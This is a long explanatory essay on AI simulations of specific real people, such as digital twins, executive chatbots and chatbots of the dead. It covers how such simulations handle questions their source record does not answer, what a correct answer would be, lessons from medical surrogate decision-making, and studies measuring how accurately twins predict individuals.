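# How a model simulating a specific real person should handle questions beyond their record

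## What these simulations are and where their record ends

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions as though it were a particular real person. Researchers use such models to predict how people would answer a survey. Companies set them up so that staff or customers can consult someone too busy to see them, and families use them to have something like a conversation with a relative who has died. The model works from material by or about the person, such as an interview, old messages or survey answers, and sometimes only a paragraph from a relative. That material is the record, and a model set up to answer from it is a simulation. Researchers usually call a simulation a "digital twin" when it draws on one individual's own data.

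*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins made from existing survey panels, describes a twin's task as answering new questions as the person it simulates would. The study also calls every twin "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person. Users will therefore eventually ask something beyond the record, meaning a question that nothing in the record answers directly.

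Many AI assistants hold personal data without raising this problem. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personalised agents, which are tools adapted to a user's preferences, from personal agents, which replicate the user's voice and reasoning. An assistant that books aisle seats because its owner likes them is only personalised. The problem arises with personal agents because they can attribute to their owners statements the owners never made.

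### One question, four simulations

Take the question whether full-time staff should work four days a week for five days' pay, and imagine four people who never addressed it.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views of society. They then gave a model each transcript and told it to answer survey questions "exactly as this person would". One participant might be a receptionist whose transcript has a good deal about her shifts and her children but nothing about the length of the working week.

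Another is an executive whose chatbot answers employees from her speeches and internal memos. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, has opened such a chatbot to more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Meta is building one of Mark Zuckerberg, according to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026). An employee who asks the executive's chatbot about a four-day week may take the reply for company policy.

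A daughter asks a simulation of her father, who died eight years ago, what he thinks of a four-day job she has been offered. The record of him may be very small. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built chatbots of dead relatives and friends from the bereaved person's brief description of the dead person's character and way of talking.

The last of the four is a man who joined an online opinion survey. He gave his age, income, religion and politics, and answered some questions. A researcher wants to fill in his answer to a question he was never asked. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a prompt for this. It lists the participant's demographic details, adds any earlier answers, and instructs the model, "Do not hedge or speak in generalities".

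A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents used in place of human ones or alongside them. As Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Twin-2K-500*, researchers can also generate a silicon sample from demographic categories or hypothetical life stories, with no real individual behind any member. Questions beyond the record become a problem when a simulated respondent represents a real person, because that person can be misquoted.

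### How a simulation is made

Builders usually start from an ordinary language model and bring the record to it by prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning.

Prompting is the simplest method. The builder pastes the record into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it produces anything. Park and colleagues did this with their transcripts, in which participants' answers average about 6,500 words, and followed each transcript with up to four survey questions. The model had to repeat one of the offered options word for word or give a number. Toubia and colleagues built records for the same purpose by asking 2,058 participants about 500 questions each, including 279 personality test items, 85 cognitive ability test items, and 40 decisions on whether to buy a product at a given price. When the whole record is in the prompt, the model could in principle detect that the receptionist never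 mentioned the working week.

Retrieval suits bigger archives. Wellyanto and colleagues simulated a member of their own team from ten years of personal messages, which is a lot to paste in whole. Their system instead searches the archive during the conversation and gives the model only the handful of passages it finds. The search may miss a remark the person did make, so that a question wrongly appears to be beyond the record. Searches of this type also generally return the closest matches, even if they are only distantly related to the question. The executive's chatbot may therefore receive three paragraphs about holiday allowance and use them to construct an opinion on the four-day week.

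Fine-tuning means training the model further on the record. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reflect the person's phrasing and opinions, but it doesn't store the record as text. Unless the builder keeps a copy of the record, nobody can check whether the person wrote anything that supports a given answer.

The same word also covers a different procedure. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on *other* participants' interviews and survey answers, so that it learned how people's accounts of their lives relate to their opinions, and then tested it on participants left out of the training. For each of them, the model combined the participant's own interview with patterns it had learned from other people.

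### Why there is always an answer

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ are the tokens (words or parts of words) in the text so far. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

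In a prompted simulation, the model's input contains the person's record and the question. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and these always add up to one, so there is always a token to draw. A thin record changes only which tokens are likely. A reply such as "I never really thought about that" appears only if the prompt or the training has made it likely.

The receptionist's answer depends partly on her complaints about her shifts, which make some continuations more likely than others. The rest comes from the model's general training text, which contains a lot by and about people of her age, job and politics. Both influences shape the same words at the same time, and the whole reply is in her turns of phrase. It may be right, but a reader can't tell from its tone which parts are based on what she said and which on what other people wrote.

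Shanahan and colleagues liken the model to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a part, and they illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object and keep it secret does not settle on one (unless it has somewhere to write it down). It generates each yes or no to fit its earlier answers. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then has the chatbot regenerate that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A view on the four-day week can come about in the same way. The model does not contain the father's opinion, so the chatbot composes one that fits the few sentences his daughter supplied, and on a second try it might compose the opposite.

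Their account concerns the raw model, before the further training that turns it into a commercial product. That training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual methods encourage guessing instead, because most tests of language models reward it. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p points on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero.

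A simulation's instructions can add to this pressure. The survey prompt quoted above forbids hedging. The answer format that Park and colleagues used has one field per question and no place to note that the transcript does not cover the subject. That is reasonable in an experiment that measures predictions, but much less so in a chatbot that employees consult.

Some developers of role-playing models do try to reward restraint. The scoring rubrics in *MOA* (2025) require a refusal when a question exceeds a character's knowledge, and they mark down a confident answer about an attribute the character's description never mentions. But they also mark down a reply in which the model says it is an AI. Under these rubrics, a simulation of the dead father would have to decline the daughter's question while still pretending to be him.

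### Three kinds of gap

A record can lack a fact about the person's life, an opinion the person never expressed, or any mention of events after the record ended. The model should treat these gaps separately because they differ in whether a true answer exists and who could supply it.

Suppose the daughter asks whether her father ever worked a four-day week himself. The question has a true answer, even if it isn't in the record. An old payslip or a former colleague might supply it, and an invented answer is false if the payslip contradicts it. Sometimes the model can infer a fact that the record supports but doesn't state. Park and colleagues give the case of a participant who mentions being enrolled in school. The interview contains nothing about whether the participant has a supervisor at work, but the model can reason that a full-time student probably has no job and so no supervisor. That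 inference is sensible, but it would be wrong about a student who works evenings in a bar.

A person may have no opinion on a subject they have never spoken about. The executive might have a settled view of the four-day week that she has kept to herself, or she might never have thought about it, and her speeches and memos would look the same either way. Evaluators of role-play tend to sort questions by what the character ought to know. The grading instructions in *ANIMASK* (2026), for instance, label a question "should know" or "should not know", and count it as a violation to reveal knowledge the character cannot have or to fail to show knowledge the character should have. An unexpressed opinion does not fit well under either label. The executive is certainly capable of having one, but only she can say whether she does and what it is.

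Two dates matter for questions about events after the record ends, the date of the last entry and the date the model's training ended. Shanahan and colleagues discuss a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which therefore names France, the 2018 winner, as champion. In a simulation of a real person, the training text often extends past the record instead. The father died eight years ago, but the model's training text may run until last year and include many articles about four-day-week trials that he did not live to read about.

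Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, examine how such later knowledge gets into a performance. They have models play historical and fictional characters and ask them about modern inventions or present-day figures from outside the character's world. The correct choice is to decline. They also ask separately whether the character would know of the thing. A model can answer "no" and still give the true answer to the concrete question from its own stored knowledge. For the present-day figures, they confirm that the model has the fact by asking for it again while the model plays that figure. They call the confirmed cases "parametric override" (a model's parameters are its weights). The error is easy to catch when a medieval king explains smartphones, but much harder when a father gives a plausible opinion about last year's trials, because only the dates reveal it.

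Manning and colleagues, following a scheme by Morris and Brubaker, treat the cutoff as a design choice. The builder can keep a chatbot of a dead person fixed in time or let it change as time passes and new information comes in. For a living person, the builder can keep adding to the record. The father's record can grow too, if an aunt finds a box of letters, but it can never include his reaction to anything that happened after his death.

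### The four responses and the people they affect

A simulation can extrapolate, flag, ask the person or refuse when a question goes beyond the record. Extrapolating means giving an answer the person never gave, inferred from the record or from what similar people say. The executive's chatbot might reply, in her voice, that she would support a four-day week if output held up. Flagging means giving the inferred answer and saying that it is inferred. The chatbot might say that she has not addressed this, but that going by her memos on flexible hours, she would probably want a trial first. Asking means forwarding the employee's question to the executive and telling the employee so. Refusing means replying only that her record has nothing on the subject. Asking and refusing are both ways to abstain, which means giving no answer in the person's name.

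Checking with the real person is not always possible. The executive can read a forwarded question, and researchers could contact the receptionist or the survey respondent again, though they often build a simulation to avoid that expense. The father is dead, so nobody can ask him, but his daughter's chatbot can still flag an answer as a guess. This is easier when it speaks about him in the third person. Manning and colleagues compare chatbots that do this with chatbots that speak as the dead person ("I miss you"). "He would probably have told you to take it" is clearly a guess in a way that "Take it, love" is not. Users may still treat a third-person chatbot as the person it describes. One man in the study addressed his as Grandpa and asked, "What would you tell me if you were here?"

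The person being simulated has the most obvious stake, since an extrapolated view can circulate as that person's own. How much say these people had beforehand varies widely. The participants in the study by Park and colleagues agreed to let researchers build models of how they might answer questions, and they can withdraw that consent. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) observes that most of the dead never explicitly agreed to such models. The executive can at least issue a correction if she finds out what her chatbot told people.

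A simulation can harm its users by answering too freely or by refusing too often. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* warns of people who make life decisions "because my AI mom said so", and the daughter with a job offer is close to doing that. But a chatbot that refuses every question her father never discussed would be little use to her, and an employee who gets only refusals from the executive's chatbot will stop consulting it.

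Third parties have the least control, and often do not know that a simulation is involved. When the employee tells his team that the boss favours a four-day week, any flag attached to the remark will probably be lost as people repeat it around the office. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine an assistant that answers email as its owner would, "with recipients none the wiser". They also mention people who did not choose to be in the record, such as friends whose messages are in a private archive and who never agreed to their use. The simulated answer of the man in the opinion survey may only ever appear as part of a percentage, and readers cannot tell which of the people counted in it actually answered the question.

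## What a correct answer would be when the person never gave one

When a question goes beyond the record, the natural standard for judging a simulation's answer is what the person would say. That phrase can mean several different things, and a reply can be right in one sense and wrong in the others.

### Four meanings of "what would she say?"

Suppose the executive's record contains two remarks that are relevant to the four-day week. She has told staff for years that she judges people by results, not hours, and she once wrote in a memo that teams should organise their own work.

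Her *cold answer* is what she would reply today if someone asked without warning. For example, an employee asks her in the lift an hour after a client complained about slow service, and she says no because customers need someone there on Fridays.

Her *considered answer* is what she would say after thinking it over. After a weekend with the figures on overtime and sick leave, she would have one department try it for six months.

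The *implied answer* is what follows from the values she has stated. If results matter and hours don't, and teams organise their own work, then any team that meets its targets can take Fridays off. The implied answer is therefore yes, though she might be surprised that it follows from her own memos.

The *authorised answer* is what she would let someone say in her name. In this case, it is "The company has made no decision", because she wouldn't want staff to hear anything else before she has spoken to the board.

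Each of these needs a different check. A phone call would settle the cold answer, at least for that day and that wording. To check the considered answer, someone must first decide how long she gets to think and what she reads, and different sensible choices might lead her to different conclusions. Anyone with the record can argue about the implied answer, but people's values conflict, and they seldom say how much weight they give each one. Only the executive can settle the authorised answer.

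A test on held-out questions, which the person has answered but which were not used to build the simulation, usually measures the cold answer, since most people fill in surveys without stopping to reflect. A high score is therefore weak evidence about the other three answers.

### When there is no view to predict

The executive in this example has a view in every case. Survey researchers have long doubted that most people have views on most subjects.

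The political scientist Philip Converse raised the doubt in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. As Tom Smith (1981) explains in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate that followed, many individuals changed sides while the totals hardly moved. Answers from 1956 predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 ones, whereas we would expect them to predict the 1960 answers less well if people were gradually changing their minds.

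Converse proposed that some people held a fixed opinion and the rest picked a side more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. He called these guesses "nonattitudes". If so, people who switched sides between the first two interviews were guessing, and their second answer should not predict their third. Those who gave the same answer twice were a mixture of opinion holders and guessers who happened to repeat themselves, so their answers should predict the third, but imperfectly. The results matched these predictions almost exactly on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and less well on other questions.

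In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the fictional "Public Affairs Act of 1975" should be repealed, and 33% took a side. Bishop called these replies "pseudo-opinions", according to the university's short notice about the experiment, *Vanity Fair* (2019). When the choices included "no opinion", at most 10% judged the law, according to Psych Web's *other problems with polls*. The polling company YouGov later repeated the experiment in Britain, where 18% offered an opinion, as Jonathan Jones reported in *The Spectator*.

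Some of these people had a basis for their answers. Smith describes a similar study by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked about the Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure law on bank regulation. Many respondents apparently inferred from the name that it was meant to fight inflation, and supported it because they wanted lower inflation. In Britain, *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that respondents worked out what the question probably meant and then answered based on their party loyalties, and it also rejected the idea of a "mental coin flip". A simulation that guesses from the wording of a question and the person's politics may therefore be reproducing something that survey respondents do.

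In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed how people compose such answers on the spot. They used a pilot survey that reached 457 Americans in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June, with questions on job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Half the respondents answered each question and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds. Before answering, the other half had to say what each side of the issue brought to mind. Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% of the first group showed some ambivalence, compared with roughly 75% of the second.

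Zaller and Feldman concluded that most people have reasons for both sides and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. One respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools.

Suppose four-fifths of the receptionist's thoughts about a four-day week favour it. If she answers from the first thought that comes to mind, she says yes with probability 0.8, and she gives the same answer in two interviews with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If she goes by the majority of three independent thoughts, she says yes with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. Her immediate and considered answers can therefore differ even though nothing about her has changed.

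A simulation that always said yes would match her cold answer 80% of the time, more often than she would match herself, so the retest ceiling is not a strict upper limit. But the simulation would not show that she is torn.

Christopher Achen and other critics of Converse argued that most people do have stable attitudes and that vague questions make them look unstable. If they are right, the simulation has a definite view to find. On Converse's account there may be none, and on Zaller and Feldman's the correct prediction is a spread of answers. In a review, Smith favours a continuum from firm opinions to none, which seems most sensible because stability varies so much with the subject and the person. Zaller and Feldman report that answers are steadier on matters close to everyday life. A receptionist who works shifts, for example, probably has a real opinion about the working week but may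 have none about how governments should regulate stablecoins. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, those whose reasons all pointed the same way gave the same answer a month later 87% to 96% of the time. For people with evenly balanced reasons the figure was 50% to 59%, though there were at most 11 of them on any issue.

"No opinion" can be the accurate simulation, but it can mean different things, for example "I've never thought about it" or "I can see both sides." In the American election surveys that Smith examined, about a third to a half of the people who took no side were ambivalent rather than indifferent. Indifference and ambivalence are separate predictions about a person, and a simulation can get either one wrong.

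The correct answer also depends on the question's format. Schuman and Presser found that explicitly offering "don't know" typically raised the share of respondents who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. When a survey omits that option, a simulated respondent who takes a side on the Public Affairs Act may be doing what the real man would have done. But taking a side on the same law in the executive's chatbot gives employees the false impression that she has a position on something she has never heard of.

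### What medicine has learned from speaking for patients

Doctors face a harder version of this problem when a patient can no longer make decisions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* sets out the usual order of standards. Doctors follow the patient's written instructions if there are any. Otherwise a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to decide as the patient would have, which is called substituted judgment. If the surrogate knows too little about the patient's preferences to do that, they stop trying to predict the patient's decision and choose whatever would be best for the patient.

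Surrogates predict patients' treatment wishes correctly less often than families might hope. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the same researchers' 2006 review of 16 studies. In each study, patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, for example whether they would want resuscitation if they were in a coma and unlikely to recover, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

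Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule based on what most Americans want, with no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

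When surrogates are asked what a patient would choose, they may partly be answering a different question, such as what they would choose themselves or what would be best for the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships about hypothetical end-of-life decisions and found that participants expected their partners to choose much as they would themselves. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates attended more to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. If a daughter picks the treatment she thinks kindest and her parent would have chosen another, she may not have been trying to predict her parent's choice.

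*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on a patient's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and similar material, with permission, and asking it what the patient would want. The model would also estimate how strong and how certain that preference was, and how the patient would want others to reach the decision. The proposal was hypothetical, but a research team has since built a related system with other machine-learning methods. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's accuracy reached 70.6%. That is about as accurate as typical surrogates, though the figures come from different patients and questions.

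One objection is that a model cannot appreciate a patient's reasons, so using it fails to respect the patient as someone who once made decisions. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to appreciate those reasons either. If a son remembers his mother saying she wouldn't want a ventilator, doctors take that seriously even if he never understood why. They add that a model could point to evidence, such as an old email in which a patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. This reply works only if someone checks that the email exists and that the model's interpretation matches what the patient meant.

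Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who worked on the system that reached 70.6%, raised the more worrying possibility that a fine-tuned model might default to the view most common in its general training text, even when the patient held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that builders can address and test. They may be right, but average accuracy could hide the problem, since a model that always gave the majority view would be right about most patients while failing those who disagree with the majority, who most need a personal prediction.

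A deeper difficulty with testing is that an incapacitated patient cannot confirm the answer, and one who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictions on healthy people in imagined situations, as the surrogate studies did, and comparing the model's accuracy with that of relatives rather than with perfect accuracy. This comparison is fair, but it measures what people say about a hypothetical illness.

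It also conflicts with what Earp and colleagues say they want to predict. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the system should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues chose the one that best fits the patient's values. If a morbid fear of needles would have made someone refuse a drip, they argue, doctors should not withhold the drug for that reason once the person is unconscious. In the terms used above, they want the implied answer, not the cold one. But the accuracy figures come from comparisons with what people said they would choose, so a system that correctly looked past the fear of needles would be marked wrong.

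### Whether a good prediction gives authority to speak

Predicting a person's answers accurately does not by itself entitle a simulation to speak for them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a separate moral claim, that others ought to act on the answer. Accuracy helps only with the factual question.

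In medicine, the moral claim has strong support because the patient can't speak and someone has to decide whether to continue treatment. Accuracy doesn't determine who decides. Relatives keep that role even though a crude statistical rule predicted patients' wishes as well as they did, and Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether the decision or the person making it matters more.

Patients care about accuracy when they choose whom to trust. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. This is a good argument for letting people appoint a predictor in advance, but it doesn't justify using one they haven't appointed. Some patients may also object to particular methods, such as guessing their wishes from social media posts, even if those methods work well. Earp and colleagues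 accept that these patients should be free to decline.

The executive's case is weaker than the patient's, because she is available and the question can wait. Suppose her chatbot correctly predicts that she will announce a four-day week on Monday, and tells an employee so in her voice the Thursday before. The announcement was still hers to make, just as a husband who is certain his wife will accept a job offer can't accept it for her. She hadn't yet told the board, and she could still have changed her mind.

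If she gave the chatbot permission to answer certain questions, accuracy would matter a great deal, because she would be relying on it to stay close to her views. The chatbot might even predict well which statements she would allow, but it would not have her permission to make them until she gave it.

Predictions about a person can still be legitimate. "She would probably want a trial first" is a claim about the executive, like one a colleague might make, and it needs good evidence more than it needs her authority. If a chatbot that her company has set up to speak as her says "I want a trial first", that statement needs her authority as well as good evidence.

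### Matching the target to the use

For the man in the opinion survey, the correct answer is the one he would have ticked if asked that exact question with the options real respondents had, even if he would have ticked it without much thought, because that is what the researcher wants to know. A researcher who wants to know what the public would think after hearing the arguments needs considered answers, and must test the simulation against people who have actually heard them. The same applies to the receptionist's simulation.

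The executive's chatbot should give employees only authorised answers when it speaks in her voice. Her speechwriter could reasonably use the same model to guess her considered answer, because she would read the draft before anyone took it as her position.

Suppose a daughter asks a model simulating her late father whether she should take a job. The answer he would have given before hearing any details is of little use to her, since it might depend on whether he had slept badly. She wants to know what he would have advised after hearing about the job, the pay and her reasons for wanting it. The few sentences she has given the model about his character can't show how he would have weighed all that. At best they support an implied answer, for instance that a man who always put family before money would have liked the extra day at home. He can no longer authorise anyone to give that answer for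 him, but she can still find it useful as a thought about him.

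## How closely simulations match the people they copy

In 2025, researchers at Columbia University reported that their digital twins were about 88% as accurate on held-out questions as people repeating their own answers. Later that year, a larger team that included most of the same researchers tested twins of the same people on new questions and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and the people's. The two studies used different questions, but a good deal of the difference in their results comes from how they scored the answers.

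### Accuracy and the average answer

For a question with a numerical scale, researchers often define accuracy as follows:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

For numeric questions, accuracy is 1 − error/range, where the error is the distance between the prediction and the real answer. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so if a person answers 5 and the simulation predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For questions with categories, accuracy is the proportion of exact matches.

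Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a program predicts 4 for all of them. Its errors are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.2/6 = 0.80. The program needs no information about any of the five, only the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question. Even picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random would score 0.67 on average.

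People don't reproduce their own answers perfectly either, so researchers often divide by the retest ceiling:

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the simulation ÷ accuracy of people's own repeated answers

This adjustment is reasonable, since a simulation can't fairly be expected to predict changes of mood, but it also makes an uninformative prediction look better. If the five people score 0.85 when they answer the question again, the program that predicts 4 for everyone has a normalised accuracy of 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or 94%, and its maker could truthfully claim that it is 94% as accurate as the people themselves.

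An accuracy score means little until we know what the simulation would have scored without the person's record. A more useful figure is how much of the gap the simulation closes between that baseline and the retest ceiling, which is how consistently people repeat their own answers when asked again.

### Correlation across people and across questions

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If x stands for the real answers, y for the predictions, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, then

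r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

What r tells us about a simulation depends on which answers go into it.

Researchers can calculate the correlation, r, between the predictions and the real answers to one question across everyone who answered it. It is high if the simulation predicts higher answers for the people who gave higher answers. The program that predicts 4 for everyone gets no credit, because its predictions don't vary. Predictions of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for the same five people would have a correlation of 1, even though each is a point too high and their accuracy is only 0.83.

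Researchers can also calculate r for one person across all the questions that person answered. Suppose the man in the opinion survey rates three statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). He gives 7 to "Honesty matters at work", 1 to "I would share a news story I knew was false", and 3 to "Full-time staff should work four days for five days' pay". If the average answers are 6.5, 1.5 and 4.5, predicting those averages gives a correlation of 0.95 with his answers, even though it wrongly predicts that he leans towards supporting the four-day week. The correlation is high because he answers the first two questions much as almost everybody does.

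The gap between these two correlations is large in real data. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had several language models answer the held-out questions in Twin-2K-500, the Columbia group's survey data. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

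Individual fidelity is how well a simulation predicts the way one person differs from the average, and only the correlation across people measures it. But correlation doesn't show whether predictions are consistently too high or too low, so a good test needs both accuracy and correlation, with baselines for each.

### What long surveys and interviews achieve

The 88% figure comes from Twin-2K-500, in which Toubia and colleagues tested digital twins on 88 held-out questions from well-known experiments on reasoning errors and a set of purchase decisions. The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, which is 88% of the 81.72% that participants scored when they answered the same questions again. Random guessing scored 59.17%, so the twins' improvement over guessing was about 56% of the participants' improvement. That is less impressive than 88%, and random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. The paper did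 not compare the twins with simulations that had only demographic details.

Park and colleagues' interview study reported a similar main result. Its first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), found that the simulations predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants' own repeated answers did. The paper was later retitled *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. The current version, which has a third title, uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds several baselines.

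The main test uses 150 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. Most answers are categories, so Park and colleagues count how often a simulation's answer exactly matches the person's.

| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
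| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The participant's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, the highest score possible for a prediction that is the same for everyone. Demographic details added about one percentage point to that score. The combined record added 13.5 points, two-thirds of the distance to the retest ceiling, which is good evidence that the model used what it knew about each person.

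The model had to do more than copy answers from the record. Park and colleagues removed each question from the survey material before asking it. They also screened all 54,694 pairings of GSS and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 GSS questions as a result. They estimate that the interview contains the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more.

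Much of a long interview is also redundant. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%, so most of the useful information was in the content of participants' answers rather than their wording.

On the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), profiles simulated from the combined record had a correlation of 0.86 with participants' real profiles, against 0.95 when participants retook the questionnaire. But demographic details alone produced a correlation of 0.73. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a simulation can match the general shape of someone's profile with very little information about them. The average error is more informative. On a five-point scale, it was 0.65 with demographic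 details, the same as predicting the sample's average for everyone. The combined record reduced it to 0.47, and it was 0.30 when participants retook the questionnaire.

In five games with real money, participants made choices such as how much to share with a stranger. The combined record, which included two hours of conversation about their lives, did not help the model predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the combined record, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21, so there was something stable to predict.

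### Nineteen new studies

A simulation may do well on famous surveys and experiments partly because the model's training text contains many published results. To avoid this, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to take part in 19 further studies, many with new material. In total, 1,784 people took part in at least one study. Topics included hiring algorithms, misinformation, online privacy and luxury goods. The researchers specified 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing a participant would be to share a particular article. *Science Advances* published the results in 2026.

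GPT-4.1 received each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and then answered the new ones as that person. The researchers repeated this with 14 demographic details and again with no information about the person.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
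| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means that predictions on a scale from 1 to 7 were off by about one and a half points on average. Giving the model a person's full record reduced that error by less than a tenth of a point compared with giving it no information. The full record's advantage over demographic details was too small to distinguish from chance.

The correlations show a clearer benefit from the record, but they are low. Peng and colleagues compare the correlation of 0.20 to the one between people's height and their intelligence. The correlation of 0.080 without personal information comes from some participants seeing different versions of a question and the model's answers varying with the version, not from information about the participants.

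The record improved the correlation but barely changed accuracy, which can happen when predictions rank people better but are still just as far off. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. With demographic details, the model might predict 3 for both. With the full record, it might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the second pair is in the right order. The full record had a similar effect on the actual question about lack of control, raising the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Such a simulation could help a company guess which employees would welcome a four-day week more than others, but it would be a much worse guide to whether a particular employee supports it.

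Peng and colleagues got similar results with different models. They tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.232.

To check whether the records were at fault, the researchers also trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, on the same records together with other participants' real answers to each new question. Even with 650 participants to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. So records made of personality tests and reasoning puzzles probably contain limited information about how someone will react to a new advertisement or a hiring algorithm. The twins matched the correlation XGBoost achieved after learning from about 180 people, even though they had seen nobody's answers to the new questions.

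### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues went on to examine how the twins' answers were wrong, and describe five distortions.

The most general problem is called insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from the people's by an average of 0.252, but from the answers the model gave with no personal information by only 0.175. The record moved the model away from its default answers, but usually not far enough.

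When the twins' answers did shift, they tended to shift towards a stereotype. The twins' answers were just 0.132 away from those of simulations given only demographic details.

Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, a pattern Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Accuracy across the whole sample may therefore overstate how well a simulation represents a poor person with radical views.

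The twins showed a consistent ideological bias in their opinions. They were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising. A company that consulted twins of its staff before introducing a hiring algorithm would probably underestimate the opposition.

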